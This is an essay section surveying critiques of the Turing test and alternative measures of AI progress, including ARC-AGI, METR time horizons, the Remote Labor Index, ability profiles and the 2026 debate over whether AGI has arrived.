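In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, that judges could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. They could ask about associations that people have without noticing, such as how good a name "Flugly" is for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. Most people have an opinion, although nobody taught it to them. The judge would ask a sample of people the same questions beforehand and see which contestant's ratings were closer to theirs. French also proposed measuring reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly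 faster if they have just seen "bread", and a machine without the same associations would not show the same pattern.

French concluded that the test detects intelligence shaped by a human body and culture, not intelligence in general. An intelligent machine with a different history would fail it.

Organisers can deal with reaction times by delaying the replies. It is harder to exclude the questions about names, because Turing let the judge ask almost anything. But a machine may not need to have lived a human life to answer them, because people's associations show up in their writing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human judges could barely tell people's word associations from a machine's. Trained programs did better, so there were still differences that a well-prepared judge might find. These differences could show that a contestant was not a person, but not that it was less intelligent.

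Defenders of the test mostly concede this objection. Shieber calls the arguments that intelligence doesn't require passing the test "simple, clear, uncontroversial". A failure is informative only if the judge can say what gave the machine away, because a machine might fail for losing track of a simple story, which is a fault that matters, or merely for spelling too well.

### Using win rates to guide research

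Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* addressed researchers who might treat passing the test as their goal. Besides making the comparison with flight, it objects that the test gives little idea of what to improve. Developers cannot tell from a win rate of 40 per cent whether their machine reasons badly, forgets what the judge said or punctuates unnaturally. According to Gonçalves, Hayes and Ford also thought the goal was circular, because nobody could define human conversational competence except as the ability to pass.

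Jones and Bergen's results support the complaint that the Turing test is a poor guide for developers. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it could write working software. Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its win rate without changing its weights. A developer who used these results to set priorities would have worked on a model's slang before its reasoning.

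The result also varies with the judge. Llama 3.1 fooled people from Prolific much more often than it fooled undergraduates. Kabbach would expect this, because judges go by what seems normal to them, and their verdicts don't mean much unless the contestants have roughly the same idea of normal. Researchers could use the same panel every time, but its members might improve with practice, and nobody with a different panel could reproduce their results.

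Hayes and Ford's complaint that the test rewards deception is also hard to dismiss. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". Developers who trained a model to do well would be teaching it to make false claims about itself, such as that it had a childhood. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) objects to linking the two. Gonçalves answers that deception was only a playful means to an end. That is fair to Turing, but a machine that truthfully says it is a machine would still fail the test.

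Each game also provides very little information, because the judge only picks one contestant or the other. Suppose that a machine's true win rate is 45 per cent and researchers want to distinguish this from 50 per cent. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that does. They need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

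games, where d is the difference between the two rates. The 0.25 is the variance of a single game with even odds, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the two risks. If d is 0.05, n is 784.

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% | Total time at 5 minutes a game | Total time at 2 hours a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 196 | 16 hours | 392 hours |
| 45% | 784 | 65 hours | 1,568 hours |
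| 49% | 19,600 | 1,633 hours | 39,200 hours |

GPT-4.5's 254 games were plenty to show that it did better than chance, but would be too few to rank two similar models. Telling apart a machine that wins 45 per cent of the time from one that wins 50 per cent would take about 1,570 games for each, because both win rates are uncertain.

The Turing test also cannot measure further improvements in a machine's intelligence once judges cannot tell it from a person. The systems that produced new mathematics in 2026 would not score any higher on the test for having done so.

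### The case for open questions

The test's most valuable feature is that the judge can ask about anything and then follow up. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, trace this idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who thought that a machine might produce words but could never arrange them to reply appropriately to everything people said to it.

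The questions in a fixed exam can end up in a machine's training data, but developers cannot prepare the machine for a particular question that nobody has thought of yet. Follow-up questions also help show whether a contestant understands its own answers. If it explains why ice floats, the judge can ask what would happen to the fish in a pond if ice sank.

None of this requires the machine to pretend to be human. Rapaport notes that Turing compared a version of the game without the human contestant to a viva voce, an oral examination that can show whether a student "really understands something" or has learned it by rote. An examiner can test a machine's understanding in the same way, even knowing that it is a machine.

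### A thought experiment or a test

Gonçalves thinks that critics such as Hayes and Ford misread Turing's 1950 paper, which he regards as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do. Just over three of its 28 pages introduce the imitation game, six explain computers, and more than 18 deal with objections and learning machines. Hayes and Ford saw the changing versions of the game as poor design, but Gonçalves sees them as concessions to Turing's opponents. For example, Jefferson had imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a real one and expected the real turtle to expose the fake. Turing's game similarly gives the machine a human rival.

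On this account, later researchers changed the meaning of the test. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky treated it as a definition of the problem AI should solve and never considered running it. Weizenbaum then used ELIZA to study how easily a simple program could mislead people, and the Loebner Prize turned this into an annual contest.

Turing's words do not fully fit this reading. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a machine that learns to answer unrestricted questions as a person would. But its builders would still need a way to tell whether the machine could do this.

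The historical defence also supports Turing more than it supports the test. If he never meant the game to measure progress, researchers have even less reason to use it that way, and Hayes and Ford's practical advice was that they shouldn't.

Gonçalves argues that passing the test has nevertheless taught researchers that machines improved markedly once they had enough data and computing power, and that they mastered language from patterns of use instead of hand-written rules. These discoveries are important, but researchers made them by building and studying language models, and could have made them without the test.

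### The Royal Society's anniversary meeting

The Royal Society held a meeting in London on 2 October 2025 to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (Royal Society, 2025) lists panels on what Turing meant, whether his test is still relevant, and what the Turing test of the future should be. More than 175 people attended and over 1,000 watched online, according to *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (University of Southampton, 2025).

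Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that the speakers at a meeting hosted by the computer scientist Wendy Hall agreed it was time to retire the test. Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, counted seven different imitation games in the paper and said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball sums up the experts' verdict on the test as "pretty meaningless, and always was".

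The speakers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, malm's account of attending the event, notes that most of them were academics and few came from industry. Some, like Marcus, were already prominent critics of language models.

Some of their arguments also go too far. If the test measured only gullibility, ELIZA should do about as well as GPT-4.5 with its persona, but it does far worse. Dillon said language models make the test irrelevant because they just predict the most obvious thing to come next. Like Block, she argued from how the machine works, but her example is much less clear than his because predicting the next word can take reasoning, as in Sutskever's example of the detective story.

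The philosopher Shannon Vallor suggested asking what exactly a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent. This question is more useful because people can answer it without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Researchers seem to have moved in this direction already. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, though its focus on human likeness still influences discussions of AGI.

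### Expert judges with no time limit

Suppose experts in a three-party Turing test could question both contestants for as long as they liked. They could teach the contestants an invented card game, then change a rule several days later and ask them to play. They could also ask for a proof, point out a gap and see who could repair it. A machine that passed would have shown much more than an ability to charm the judges, and it could not have done so with a lookup table. A pass would be strong evidence that the machine could handle the range of tasks that people can do through text, although Searle could still deny that it understood anything.

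Failures, however, would reveal even less than they do now. An expert with unlimited time could keep looking until they found a reliable sign of a machine, such as its ratings of invented names. A machine could therefore outperform people at every useful task and still lose every game. Organisers could ask the experts to judge each contestant's intelligence instead of picking out the machine. But Block points out that this would be circular as a definition, since intelligence would depend on the judges' opinion of it. He adds that judges might still be prejudiced against a machine-like style of thought.

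The stricter test would also be a worse measure of progress. Most machines would probably score close to zero, however much they had improved, until one could hide every sign the experts knew how to find. The experts could at least tell developers what had given the machine away, but their time is expensive. Even with two-hour games, they would need 1,568 hours to distinguish a win rate of 45 per cent from one of 50 per cent. Developers might have withdrawn the model by then, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

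## Other ways to measure progress

Most alternatives to the Turing test don't require a machine to pass for a person, so it gains nothing by misspelling words or inventing a childhood. Its developers can also see which questions it got wrong. But the choice of questions depends on what the test's designers think intelligence is.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of questions about pronouns. He named the questions Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers have to rely on what they know about councils and protests, usually without noticing.

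In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a machine's score is the share of pronouns it interprets correctly, and guessing earns about 50 per cent. The test doesn't favour any route to AGI or require the machine to seem human, although it draws on human common sense. The only formal contest, held in 2016, offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy, but the best entry scored 58 per cent.

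Language models soon did much better. In 2019 GPT-2 got about 70 per cent on a standard set of 273 schemas without special training. Later that year researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained another model, RoBERTa, on about 40,000 similar sentences, and it reached 90 per cent, close to the human score. In 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including organisers of the contest, declared the challenge defeated but doubted that the models had acquired common sense.

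One reason for doubt is that some schemas contain clues. In "The race car passed the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can get the right answer just by associating speed with race cars. When Allen Institute researchers filtered such sentences out of a larger set, the best model scored 79 per cent and people scored 94. Later models closed much of that gap too. A deeper weakness is that the test allows no follow-up questions. A judge in a Turing test could ask why the council was worried, but a correct choice between two nouns shows very little about how the machine chose.

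Researchers suggested other replacements at the time. Scientific American describes a Construction Challenge, which would test perception and physical action, and a proposal by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute to give machines the same standardised exams as schoolchildren. By 2019 his group's program, Aristo, had scored over 90 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a science exam for 13-year-olds.

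### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill have a common flaw. Developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is the average over a range of tasks of

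D / (P + E).

D is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task differs from what the system has practised. P is the useful knowledge built into the system, and E is the useful information it gets from experience. Suppose two programs, each with a P of 0.2, reach the same skill at a task with a D of 0.6. If the first needs an E of 0.1 and the second needs 0.4, the first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. Legg and Hutter's measure would give them equal scores if they then earned the same rewards.

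The full definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate intelligence exactly this way. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles as a practical substitute. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. To make comparisons with people fairer, the puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted. ARC-AGI therefore assumes that solvers start with this human knowledge, but they can use any method.

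Early systems that searched for programs to solve the puzzles succeeded on few of the hidden ones. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7 per cent within a cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best models at the time scored below 10 per cent on it, but within a year Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 80 per cent.

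ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, run by the foundation behind the benchmark, plots scores against the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. This discourages brute force, but it captures only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence because the cost per task leaves out what the system learned beforehand. For example, o3 had trained on many of the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

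### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. An agent has to explore each game and work out its rules and goal without instructions, as *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. People could solve every game, but the best language model at launch scored 0.50 per cent.

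In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

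| Model and setting | Harness | Score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | |

The last row and Sol's score come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the models used different harnesses.

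TNW's headline goes too far, however. On the same Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol. A better harness does help Sol too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations let it finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness. But tripling 7.8 per cent gives only about 23 per cent, so the harness alone is unlikely to explain Astra's result.

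The two scores show that a language model can't be tested on its own. It needs software to pass it the state of the game and carry out its moves, and that software also determines what the model remembers. Under the Standard harness, Astra resembled a player who forgets everything between moves except a page of notes. Using the same harness for every company's model is a fair way to compare them, but it may underestimate what customers can do with them. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI expects people to use Astra. Ranking Astra above a rival based on its 99.9 per cent score with that adapter would be fair only if the rival had an equally suitable harness.

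Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it learned efficiently within each game. ARC Prize says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it had developed itself. This looks like a mixture of symbolic reasoning and world modelling, though a language model did both. The score does not measure how much relevant practice Astra had in training. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with the adapter, so a better model could gain almost nothing on that version of the test except by using fewer actions or less money.

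### Profiles of ability

A single score can hide large weaknesses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65, but that score does not show what the model is bad at.

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that includes a profile of scores on separate abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their standard as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in people's scores on many kinds of test. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed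 and the storage of long-term memories.

"A Definition of AGI" scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories, the same weakness that critics of fixed model weights point to. The total is less useful than these separate scores, because a system with perfect scores for everything except long-term storage would get 90 per cent even though it could not learn a job over several months. The total also counts every ability equally, which the theory does not require.

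Google DeepMind published a similar framework in March 2026. It lists ten cognitive abilities, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults, then report where each machine falls in the human range. The framework did not include a finished set of tests. DeepMind considered existing tests of several of these abilities inadequate, so it offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

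Neither profile requires a machine to sound human or use a particular method, but both divide intelligence the way psychologists do for people, which may not suit machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, and reject the idea of progress along a single line. A person who can explain a proof can usually follow a short story, so a test of one ability gives some information about the other, but this inference could fail for a machine.

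### Doing a job

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of jobs people ordinarily do that machines can do acceptably. The machines don't have to work the way people do. However, separate machines built for separate jobs could earn a high score without any of them being general, and Nilsson preferred a single system that people could educate for many jobs. The measure also doesn't capture partial progress, because a machine that could do 90 per cent of the work in every job, but no job completely, would score zero.

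METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, then see which ones the model finishes successfully. They fit a curve which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is a half. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that an employer could leave the model unsupervised for an hour.

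METR's original study, from March 2025, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. New tasks that take skilled people weeks would solve this, but they are expensive to build and to time.

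The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 finished projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files the freelancers had received. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The leading models of 2026 were all released after that, so the figure is a poor guide to their abilities.

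The early results show how much the choice of work matters. GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the projects, and the median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours. If k were 1, the formula would predict success on about 17 per cent of 11.5-hour tasks, ten times the actual rate. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a horizon measured mostly on software does not carry over to making an animation. METR's tasks are also easier to score automatically than design work, which is judged by a client's opinion.

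In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the free choice of questions in Turing's test. Each contestant gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, and neither contestant knows the task in advance. For example, a contestant might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

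Like Turing's open questions, the free choice of job keeps developers from preparing a model in advance. The training period also tests learning on the job, which most benchmarks leave out. But passing once would show only that the machine could do one job, and Ng does not specify how many it must do. Estimating a machine's success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 96 jobs, or 288 working days if each lasted three days. The test also excludes physical work. Ng would be content if every system failed his test, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI mislead students and executives and could create an investment bubble.

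### Imitating another machine

The Turing test can also drop the human being. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a version for any two systems, A and B. B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, with instructions to imitate B. A passes if

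Pr[B is right] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance above chance. If Claude, for example, identified an imitator correctly in 52 per cent of games, the imitator would pass with an ε of 0.05 but fail with an ε of 0.01.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine language models. In the table, "fooling" is how often a model passed for its target, and "detecting" is how often it judged correctly. The overall score is the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis index.

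| Model | Fooling | Detecting | Overall | Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
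| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs, even though the game has no prepared questions. This suggests that success at imitation is related to general ability. But the nine models vary greatly in strength. Separating strong models from weak ones is easier than ranking strong ones, so it is less clear that the game could replace benchmarks for comparing models of similar strength.

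A pass also depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 was the best at fooling others, but as a judge it did little better than chance, so even a poor imitation of it might pass. Passes don't give a consistent ranking either. If A passes against B and B passes against C, A may still fail against C. At the strictest threshold, with ε at zero, A also passed against C in just under 60 per cent of such cases. The overall scores avoid this problem by averaging over all opponents, as chess ratings do.

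A less intelligent system, B, can defeat a more intelligent imitator, A, if B has a secret. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a password shared by all copies of B. In a variant of the test, A can question a copy of B first, and could ask it for the password. Claude Opus easily detected Gemini's imitation in the ordinary game, but Gemini imitated Claude almost perfectly after questioning a copy. Other imitations got worse with this practice, perhaps because the imitator exaggerated a few features of the copy it had questioned.

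The judges asked about science, logic and coding much more often than people do in Turing tests, but most games also included questions about identity or style. So although the generalised test does not presume human likeness, it shares the original's main fault, which is that an intelligent machine can fail because it has the wrong mannerisms.

### Whether the evidence already shows AGI

Some researchers think that the search for one decisive test is a mistake. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that the accumulated evidence already shows that AI has general intelligence. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

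Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first, at about the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They say that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that nobody demands the third before calling a person intelligent. They also reject requirements for perfection, a body or a humanlike mechanism.

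Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that high scores under controlled conditions don't show flexibility in the real world. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good reason to distrust agreement on easy cases, because false confidence could do harm in unfamiliar cases. Their broader point, that people and models reach answers by different processes, is weaker against Chen and colleagues, who already accept the difference and deny that it matters.

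Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They describe AI solutions to open mathematical problems as mainly fast recombination of known techniques, but they wrote this before OpenAI's hundreds of results came out later that year. They also cite modest economic effects, but these depend partly on how quickly firms reorganise their work.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, so in his view token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, without any appeal to intelligence. But knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. And if neuroscientists completely explained the brain, the same reasoning would seem to show that people were not intelligent. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case,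 but then no machine that engineers fully understood could count as intelligent.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a system's origin is relevant evidence. A shopper can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. This supports requiring more evidence from a machine than from a person, since developers train language models on human answers, but it doesn't rule out that further testing could be enough.

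Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI seems to shift. They define it by what people can do, but when critics mention control of a body, Chen and colleagues call that requirement anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces their argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, which many philosophers reject.

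Story's objection is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on a theory of mind. Learning a job over several months is also a cognitive task, and a model with fixed weights and no lasting memory cannot do it as a person does. Chen and colleagues dismiss the related complaint that language models learn inefficiently. They say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but it assumes that intelligence is what a system can already do, which Chollet denies. The evidence from Chen and colleagues makes a good case that language models have broad abilities, but a weaker one that they can do almost everything people can.

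The choice of definition has had practical consequences. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim by OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The panel would have needed some way to choose between these measures.

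### Giving up the comparison with people

"The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues, poses three questions about an AI system and rejects matching or replacing people as the goal. CHIA summarises the questions as diversity, partnership and systemicity. Diversity is about whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role. Partnership is about whether working with it makes people more capable in the long run or leaves them dependent on it. Systemicity is about whether its use benefits society as a whole, not only the user.

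A medical example shows why partnership between people and AI needs its own measure. In 2025 researchers in Poland studied doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without the AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. But a benchmark that tested only the AI, or the doctors while they were using it, would not have detected the decline.

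These questions don't assume that a machine is humanlike or built in a particular way. They are harder to turn into scores, since people disagree about what benefits society, and the answers may differ from one hospital or school to another. They also don't measure progress towards AGI, because a narrow program that found growths without weakening doctors' skills could do well on all three while a far more general system did badly.
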